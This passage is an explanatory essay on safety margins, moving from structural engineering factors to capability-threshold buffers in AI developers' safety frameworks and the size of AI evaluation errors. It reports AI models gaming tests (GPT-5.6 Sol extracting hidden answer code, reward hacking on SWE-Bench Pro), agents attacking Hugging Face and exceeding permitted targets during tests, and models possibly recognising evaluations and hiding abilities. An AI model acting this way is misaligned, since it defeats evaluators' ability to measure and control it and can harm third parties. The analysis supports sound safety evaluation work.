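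For shear in a member with an effective depth of 200 millimetres (the distance from the compressed face to the reinforcing steel), V is 0.137 and the bias is 1.085, which gives the normal factor of 1.40. Part of the uncertainty comes from the depth, which Annex A assumes to average 5 percent less than on the drawings, with a scatter of 5 percent. If measurements removed all of this uncertainty and confirmed the planned depth, V would fall to about 0.128 and the bias would rise to 1.14. The factor would then be about 1.29, so the engineer could use a design with 8 percent less calculated strength.

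Feiri and colleagues warn that the method can give unsafe results. In one example, the strength is the product of three uncertain quantities and the partial factor is 1.6. The formula gives a reliability index of 4.29, but a detailed simulation gives 3.57, which means a failure probability about 20 times as high. In a second example with less scatter, the failure probability is about 8 times as high.

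Most of this difference comes from the assumed distributions. The simulation uses normal distributions, while Annex A does not specify one. If the three quantities in the first example were lognormal, the exact index would be about 4.2, close to the formula's result. The warning is reasonable because test data are seldom enough to tell which distribution is right, but the examples don't show that the formula is generally wrong by a factor of 20.

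### Counting the protection against mistakes

None of these methods counts the protection against human error that it removes. Teichgräber's two case studies include scatter in loads and materials and the inaccuracy of the models, but not mistakes by designers or builders. Feiri and colleagues also leave out mistakes from their variables for Annex A, which include the strength of the steel and concrete, the dimensions and the accuracy of the formulas. *Deterministic Structural Design* sets aside even ordinary uncertainty about its models. A utilisation ratio is a calculated load divided by a calculated capacity, so it can't reveal that one of them is wrong.

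Annex A comes closest to accounting for mistakes, because it requires strict quality control. Inspectors who measure the position of the bars will also notice some missing bars. But the formula lowers the safety factor only for smaller scatter, and quality control at a steelworks cannot catch a wrong load in the engineer's calculations.

The omission matters even if a committee corrects the factors as Teichgräber recommends. His simplified bridge model is detailed enough for a rough calculation. The table shows three designs, each with an added mistake that has an error factor of 2. The last design has an extra factor of about 1.08, roughly what the simulated design needs to match the standard design's notional failure probability.

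| | Standard traffic load | Simulated traffic | Simulated traffic with extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical strength ÷ average yearly maximum load | 3.56 | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| Yearly failure probability, no mistake | 5 in 100 million | 3 in 10 million | 5 in 100 million |
| Failure probability in the first year, error factor of 2 | 0.7% | 10% | 4% |

The standard and corrected designs have the same calculated safety, but the corrected one is more than five times as likely to fail after the mistake. As with the earlier member that carried only dead load, less scatter allows a weaker structure, but mistakes stay as large as before. To preserve the old protection, a committee would have to keep the old strength, and then the better model would save no material on average.

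If one bridge in a thousand contained such a mistake, the average first-year failure probability would rise by about 7 in a million for the standard design and about 40 in a million for the corrected design. Either increase is more than a hundred times the notional probability that the correction restores.

An additional check that found about four in five of these mistakes would make the lighter bridges as safe as the standard ones without the extra steel. A single check that finds 70 percent, the rate assumed in the earlier example, would fall slightly short, but two independent checks at that rate would be more than enough. The money saved on steel could help pay for these checks, but neither Teichgräber's correction nor the formula in Annex A requires more design checking in return for the lower strength.

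## Safety buffers in AI capability thresholds

Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards before their models can help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They test each model to judge how close it is to that point, but a faulty test can make a dangerous model look harmless. To allow for such errors, a developer can use a safety buffer, which means acting when test results are still some distance below the level of ability it believes to be dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed for a buffer of a factor of 6, but it dropped the number a year later. The European code of practice now asks for a margin and lets each developer choose the size.

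### Threshold, test, decision, safeguard

A developer's safety framework states in advance what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, the first major developer to publish one, describes an "if-then" structure in which, if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train stronger ones until certain safeguards exist. Version 1.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023, works in four steps (Anthropic, 2023).

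1. The threshold describes a dangerous ability. A model reaches the level called ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.
2. The test measures that ability. For self-copying, the policy lists five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spreads to badly protected computers.
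3. The decision follows from the result. If the model passes at least half the tasks, Anthropic pauses training unless the security measures for the next level are in place.
4. The safeguards include security that makes theft of the model by criminal groups unlikely. Before release, experts must also spend many hours trying to get dangerous help from the model, and fail.

In structural terms, the model's ability is the load and the safeguards are the resistance. An evaluator who underestimates the ability makes the same kind of mistake as the designers who underestimated the weight of the Quebec Bridge. A common cause is under-elicitation, for example when the model refuses a request it could carry out or the evaluator gives it poor tools.

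The 2023 policy includes precautions against this in the test itself. Evaluators train the model not to refuse the tasks, allow about $1,000 of computing for each attempt, and read the records to see why attempts failed. The scoring is also cautious, since a model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at each of five tasks has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing any one task, and about a 77 percent chance of passing at least three of the five. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts would practically always pass. The test should therefore detect a model that still fails most of the time, provided the evaluators have drawn out its full abilities.

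### A buffer of six and an interval of four

Anthropic expressed its buffer in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method gives a model abilities that would otherwise have taken four times as much calculation, effective compute has risen fourfold.

Anthropic's policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that the test would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

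Most of this buffer covers the time between tests. A model may be just short of the trigger when the evaluators test it, and they will not test it again until its effective compute has grown fourfold. At that point

remaining buffer = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

If the model reaches the trigger halfway between two tests, when effective compute has doubled since the last one, a buffer of 3 remains at the next test. The stated reason for choosing 6 instead of 4 was that training could then safely continue during the evaluations.

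Anthropic also relied on the buffer for evaluator error. In its policy, the company expects that if it discovers it has under-elicited a model already in use, it won't have to withdraw the model in most cases, "given the safety buffer". But margin used for one purpose, in this buffer or in the aircraft factor, is not available for another. In the worst case, an error that makes a model look as if it had half its effective compute would more than use up the remaining factor of 1.5.

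A buffer measured in compute also runs out sooner when progress is faster. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic uses the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months and a 1.5-fold buffer about two. If the rate of progress doubled, which in this example means 81-fold growth in a year, each buffer would last half as long.

It is uncertain whether the tests ever had a buffer of 6. Anthropic wrote only that it had aimed for this size and had chosen the 50 percent pass mark to implement it. It did not explain in the policy how passing half of a set of tasks corresponds to a sixth of the compute. An aircraft manufacturer can load a wing to 1.5 times its limit load and see whether it holds, but nobody had trained a model known to be dangerous against which the buffer could be measured.

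### What became of the number

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company removed the sixfold buffer in version 2.0, not in the rewrite of February 2026. The table compares three versions.

| Version | How often Anthropic assesses its models | Required distance from the threshold | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, and every 3 months | Aim of 6× in effective compute | Pause training |
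| 2.0, October 2024 | Every 4×, or after 6 months of improvements made after training | "Sufficiently far", with informal estimates of further progress | Do not train or release the model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A report on risks every 3 to 6 months | No number | Delay in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic said it made the change in 2024 because specific methods went out of date as research advanced, and because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer the company needed. Under version 2.0 the evaluators instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold and estimate how it would perform after more training.

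The science is immature, which is a good reason not to claim that 6 is the right number, but a weaker reason for having no minimum. The Air Corps had no theory behind its factor of 1.5 either. The less evaluators know about their own errors, the larger the margin they need. A written argument can be better than a fixed number because it can include evidence that a standard test would miss, but it also makes it easier for a company under pressure to accept a small margin as "sufficient".

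Anthropic chose the longer interval for improvements made after training because it found that testing every three months forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. More frequent tests leave more of the buffer unused, but they may also contain more errors.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, under version 3.0, the company has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. It now relies on published Risk Reports, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report if the models it covers have crossed the threshold for automating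 AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic revised the definition of that threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". In the current version, it suggests that earlier thresholds, or ones easier to measure, might be sensible triggers for milder safeguards. These would restore part of the old buffer, but the company has not adopted them.

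### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and promised "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to give notice before a model reached one. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework justified a buffer, as Anthropic had, by the gap between rounds of testing, but it asked for an "adequate" buffer without naming a size. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, attached a specific "alert threshold" to these evaluations. Such an alert protects against evaluator error only if its threshold is below the critical level by more than the evaluators' likely error.

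Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said when announcing it that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development. This is a different kind of margin, because safeguards already running protect the public even if the warning comes late. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. If these lie below the critical levels, as the name suggests, they give the company another point at which to act. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes them but criticises the framework for still depending on the company's internal judgment.

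OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability, including biology and chemistry, and sets two capability thresholds. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Reaching High therefore gives some warning of Critical. No lower threshold warns of High, so a model whose High capability goes undetected is already dangerous by OpenAI's own definition.

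*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the reports on individual models. The post adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model that reaches the Critical threshold. Without a description of the tests, outsiders cannot tell how far a result just below the High threshold is from danger.

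### Classifying a model as dangerous when the tests leave doubt

A developer can also leave a margin when it interprets the results. Under precautionary classification, it treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence rules this out. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. According to the product's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability in biology but applied the safeguards for that level anyway. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to that model's system card.

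The size of this margin depends on the quality of the evidence. The less certain evaluators are of a result, the further below the threshold a model must be for them to clear it. Building codes similarly assign larger partial factors to loads that vary more.

Precautionary classification covers only the doubts that evaluators have, which leaves a large gap. Sleipner's designers would have calculated a safety factor of about 3 for a wall that was too weak, and they had no reason to feel uncertain. An evaluator who has under-elicited a model without noticing may be just as confident that it is harmless. A fixed buffer still gives some protection in that case because it applies to every result, whether or not anyone doubts it.

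In 2026, the precautionary approach was tested on a more capable model, OpenAI's upcoming Astra. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinions. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified it as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

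The precaution was therefore correct, and gave OpenAI 25 days to prepare before it confirmed the classification. We can't say whether the precaution was necessary for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the record looks the same whether safeguards prevented an attack or no attack was possible, just as a building that stands doesn't show whether its safety factor absorbed a mistake.

When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted the full cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Restricted release works like a weight limit on a bridge. It reduces the load on the safeguards, because fewer people can try to misuse the model, but it does not strengthen them. If the evaluators have underestimated the model's ability, the mistake will probably do less harm among a few vetted users than among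 the general public.

This protection does not cover what happens inside the company. OpenAI linked its stricter controls to a separate incident in July, when its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and it strengthened its safeguards at every stage of training. Limits on users also don't restrict someone who steals the model. Anthropic therefore based the threshold in its 2023 policy on a model's underlying abilities, on the grounds that someone with a copy could almost certainly remove the trained refusals for less than 1 percent of the cost of training.

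### The European safety margin

The most detailed written requirement for a margin is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign the Code must define levels of risk in terms of measurable abilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. When they decide whether the risk from a model is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that takes account of limits, changes and uncertainties in three things:

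- the sources of the risk, for example because the model may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example because of under-elicitation, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, which users may get around or switch off.

The list resembles a set of partial factors without values. Anthropic's single factor of 6 had to cover both growth between tests and evaluator error, whereas a developer following the Code could state a separate allowance for each. Unlike the JCSS reliability targets, which exclude human error, the European margin must also account for errors by assessors.

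A developer's past accuracy could determine the size of its buffer. If its earlier tests understated what its models could do, it would have to leave a larger buffer the next time, and a developer with a good record could leave a smaller one. Building codes normally don't make this distinction. But a company that never looks for its own mistakes will appear to have a good record. The Code limits this problem somewhat by requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to their models after release and to include at least five random samples from each relevant test in their reports to the EU's AI Office.

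Developers must try to reduce the error as well as allow for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do. For example, they might give the model more computing time or better tools, or train it further for the task.

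The Code also requires a developer to act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, even if the risk is acceptable today. The developer's report must detail the margin and state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Regulators can question what the developer reports, but the European Commission requires only that the margin be "appropriate" to the risk. In an example framework based on the Code, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reduces the requirement to a single line about "appropriate safety margins", which a company could copy without having decided on a margin.

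The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that signing the code is voluntary because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to request information, inspect models or order a recall apply from August 2, 2026, so there has been little time to find out what it will accept as appropriate.

Academic advice also supports safety margins but is no more specific than the Code about how large they should be. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, first recommend setting thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" for uncertainty in estimating and reducing risk. They note that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Even a perfect capability test would therefore leave some need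 for a margin.

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. The researchers argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. A margin can only be checked against a defined limit, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

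### False alarms and delayed benefits

A test with a buffer is meant to trigger before a model is dangerous, so false alarms are part of the design. With a sixfold buffer and ninefold growth a year, the alarm would come about ten months early. If the developer then had to stop, it would lose most of a year on models that might have been harmless, and customers would lose the use of them.

How disruptive an early alarm is depends on whether the safeguards are ready. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could continue training immediately if it already had the security measures for the next level and only had to switch them on. An early alarm would then cause some inconvenience and expense, but training would not have to stop. It would cause a long delay only if a developer had let its models get ahead of its safeguards, which the policy was meant to prevent.

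The policy also allowed for tests that were too cautious. If the evaluators showed that a model was not close to the dangerous level after all, Anthropic could resume training once it had written new tests and updated the policy. This is sensible but risky, because a company facing an expensive pause has a strong reason to conclude that its tests were too cautious. Cooper also decided after the fact that the Quebec Bridge could do without part of its margin.

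Anthropic made such a revision in Version 2.0. It turned its threshold for self-copying into a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests instead of stronger safeguards, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had first considered required ASL-3 protection. It may well have been right, since it had chosen the original threshold while it was still developing a sense of the threats. Anthropic's changelog gives its reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They point out that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a weaker standard from a better-informed one.

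Delay does more harm when the dangerous ability is also useful. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers or defenders, and knowledge that could help build a biological weapon may also help cure a disease. The European Code encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing biomedical uses. Restricted release can preserve some of the benefits. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, provided for vetted cancer researchers to use biological abilities that the company would not offer to everyone. However, developers then decide who counts as trustworthy, and small organisations without the required security may have to wait.

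### A number without a basis

Critics can reasonably ask why any fixed buffer should be 6 and not 3 or 20, and the same question applied to engineers' early safety factors. Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and for erring on the side of safety while data are scarce. Even an arbitrary number has an advantage over the word "adequate", because outsiders can check whether the developer has kept to it and can propose a better one.

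The comparison with engineering is limited, however, because AI developers have nothing like the record of safe flights that supported the aircraft factor. Few models have come near the thresholds, and each new one differs from the last. Stelling and colleagues add that other industries learned from accidents, which may not be acceptable if a single accident could be catastrophic. A buffer chosen today is therefore closer to a first guess than to the factor for aircraft. Measuring how wrong past evaluations have been would give it a better basis, so the Code's reference to historical accuracy is more useful than its demand for an "appropriate" margin.

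### Competitors who leave no margin

If one developer pauses at an early warning and its competitors don't, the public may get little or no extra safety. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for its 2026 rewrite. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while a cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. In 2023 it had been stricter, refusing to count other companies' models when judging how much risk its own added, because this could lead to a "race to the bottom".

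The argument about competitors has some force, but every developer can make it by pointing to the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The argument also applies more to pausing than to buffers. A developer that will not pause alone can still test with a wide margin, publish the result and switch on its safeguards early.

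Anthropic has tried to limit how far it can rely on the argument. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. It would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. If it relies heavily on the risk from competitors to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. These commitments are weakest when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is also when the pressure to go ahead is greatest.

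Aircraft manufacturers compete on weight, but none can gain an advantage by lowering the safety factor, because federal rules require them all to use 1.5. The European Code is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it lets each signatory choose its own margin, so a developer could comply with a smaller margin than its competitors. A common minimum would prevent this only among companies that sell in Europe.

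## How large AI evaluation errors have been, and what buffer they imply

Evaluators have corrected or repeated enough AI tests to give some idea of how wrong a result can be. When a test is used to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The error factor here is a model's true ability divided by its measured ability. Errors with a factor above 1 are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look weaker than it is.

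### Three scores for one model

METR measures ability by a "time horizon". It hires skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's results on the same tasks:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

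In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts cheating attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
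| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research.

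The factor of 24 is the difference between results under two scoring rules, not a known error. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success overstates the ability of one that could not. The better rule also depends on the danger being assessed. If the threshold concerns the ability to break into computer systems, cheating with a working exploit is evidence of that ability.

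SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, gives some idea of how often a model that cheated could have succeeded honestly. Its tasks are changes that programmers once made to real software, so the answers are often available online or in the project's history. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from looking up the answer. When Jain's company, Cursor, blocked these routes, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, according to Hyrax (2026). If Cursor had counted every lookup as a failure, the score would have been about 32 percent. The model could therefore solve most of the tasks on which it had cheated. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, would have produced a much larger error here than ignoring the cheating, and a more dangerous one, because it would have understated the model's ability. METR's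 longest tasks are probably harder to solve honestly, so the same proportion may not apply to them.

### Uncertainty in an ordinary measurement

Measurements of models that cheat less are also uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that a mistake in its curve-fitting had made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, an error factor of about 0.8. The same post estimates the effect of other reasonable changes.

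| Change to the method | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Correct for errors in the human task times | about 30% lower | about 20% higher |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, similar for most others | lower for most recent models |

The first two changes move the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons in opposite directions. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The formula for the 80 percent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1 ÷ β), shows the same pattern. It gives 1.2 hours when h is 12 and β is 0.6, and 2.25 hours when h is 9 and β is 1. A developer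 whose threshold depends on reliable work may therefore be using a figure that is too low, even though the better-known 50 percent horizon is too high.

The human task times are a weak point. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). According to METR's own analysis, about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time.

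METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models progressed in 2025. More tasks reduce this uncertainty considerably. When the task set grew from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks more than doubled, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

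### Faulty problems and leaked answers

Errors in a test can affect every model that takes it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the share had risen to 42 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The old test had therefore understated the models' ability, but anyone who looked only at the rankings would have had little reason to suspect it.

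SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, had errors that could raise or lower a model's score. Each of its 500 problems describes a real software bug, which the model must fix so that the program passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One hidden test, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description did not mention.

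These flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the full set. If nobody can solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score is about 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent and were improving slowly, largely because of the test's flaws, though this could be mistaken for a limit to their ability. But OpenAI found that every leading model it examined had seen some of the problems or answers in training, which inflates scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

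OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation within five months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct programs and others accept incomplete ones. Only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, but the best score is 80.3 percent, so that model must have passed some broken tasks. Copying also contributed to the high scores. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test for this reason. In Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), another model, GLM-5.2, scores 21 percentage points lower with the exploits blocked.

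### Settings that hide ability

Two results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much under-elicitation can matter. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, originally deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with this harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose to 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is convincing, because a model that loses its plan after every move will learn slowly.

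ARC Prize, which runs the test, later scored GPT-6 Astra in both ways. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's memory features. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. Both harnesses are valid. The standard one gives every model the same conditions, which suits comparisons between companies. The other is more relevant to a safety threshold, because people who misuse a model can use its memory features too.

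Comparing scores from different harnesses also creates an error. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. That comparison suggests a 13-fold improvement, but scores from the standard harness alone show an 8-fold one.

A low score from an outside evaluator can also mean that the developer has a stronger model. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32 percent of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11 percent. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, first presented the gap as an example of differences in elicitation. According to a later note in the post, OpenAI had probably tested a better internal version. A threshold that covers a company's internal models therefore requires tests of those models,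 because results for the public version may understate the danger.

### Accidents during a test

A score buffer does not directly protect against mistakes in running a test. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm happened during the test, regardless of what score the model would have received. Anthropic disclosed its own misconfigured evaluations the same month. Such accidents resemble the unfastened hook in the first section. Evaluators can prevent them by isolating the test and limiting what the model can reach.

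OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is encouraging, but evaluators still need to isolate their tests, because a model may behave differently under other conditions.

### From an error to a buffer

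For mistakes in measurement, the calculation is simple:

buffer = error factor × growth before the next test.

The following figures are an illustration, not a recommendation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons in METR's original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between tests held every three months. The last column of the table shows how long a model would take to go from the trigger to the dangerous level if the measurement were correct.

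| Error factor | Example | Buffer | Time from trigger to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No error | 1.7 | 3 months |
| 2 | Typical uncertainty from the choice of tasks | 3.4 | 7 months |
| 6.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours against 11.3 | 11 | 14 months |
| 24 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours against 11.3 | 40 | 21 months |

Anthropic's former buffer of 6, with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, fits the same formula with an error factor of 1.5. The formula is cautious in that it covers the case where the largest error coincides with the longest wait for a test, but it leaves out the time the test takes. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement, and two weeks of growth would add about 8 percent to the buffer.

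Suppose a model became dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. With a buffer of 3.4, the developer would act at 48 hours. With a buffer of 40, the developer would act at 4 hours, so Claude Opus 4.6 would already have set off the alarm with a horizon of 12 hours, less than a tenth of the dangerous horizon. It makes more sense to settle how to score cheating, or to block it as Cursor did, than to adopt 24 as a standard allowance.

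The buffer also depends on what the test can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's earlier tasks, so a developer could not have relied on those tasks for a trigger at 48 hours. If the developer acts at 16 hours and wants a 3.4-fold buffer, those tasks can guard against a dangerous level of at most 54 hours. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, which should raise this limit.

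Faster progress would require a larger buffer or more frequent tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the doubling time of the horizon fell to two months, an error factor of 2 would require a buffer of 5.7 with tests every three months, or 2.8 with monthly tests.

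### Where the comparison with structures fails

Engineers can state a load in pounds, but AI ability has no agreed unit. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rises by a factor of 1.6 between the two harnesses, while the same change shrinks its distance from a perfect score by a factor of 373. Time horizons have a more natural unit, but METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A researcher who helped devise the measure warned in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

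Some thresholds have no number from which to measure a margin. One example is Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Even numerical thresholds are guesses, because no one has confirmed them by testing to failure. A 3.4-fold buffer below a threshold therefore gives the intended protection only if the threshold is accurate. If danger actually begins at a third of the assumed level, nearly all of the buffer is gone before any evaluator makes a mistake.

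The load also grows faster for AI than for bridges. If the horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it takes about six weeks to grow by 30 percent, the size of the traffic increase in the earlier study of German bridges. An AI developer therefore has to restore her margin with each new model, whereas a fixed margin on a bridge can last for decades.

The comparison with engineering does hold up well in one respect, because a faulty set of problems skews many models' scores at once, much as a wrong calculation weakens every aircraft of a type. One careful review is enough to find such an error, and the correction helps everyone who uses the test. But if several developers had relied on the old FrontierMath, they would all have underestimated their models, and their separate buffers would have shrunk at the same time.

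Unlike a beam, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Stelling and colleagues point out that advanced models might conceal dangerous abilities. Past errors are a poor guide to the size of errors caused by concealment, because a more capable model may be better at hiding what it can do. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

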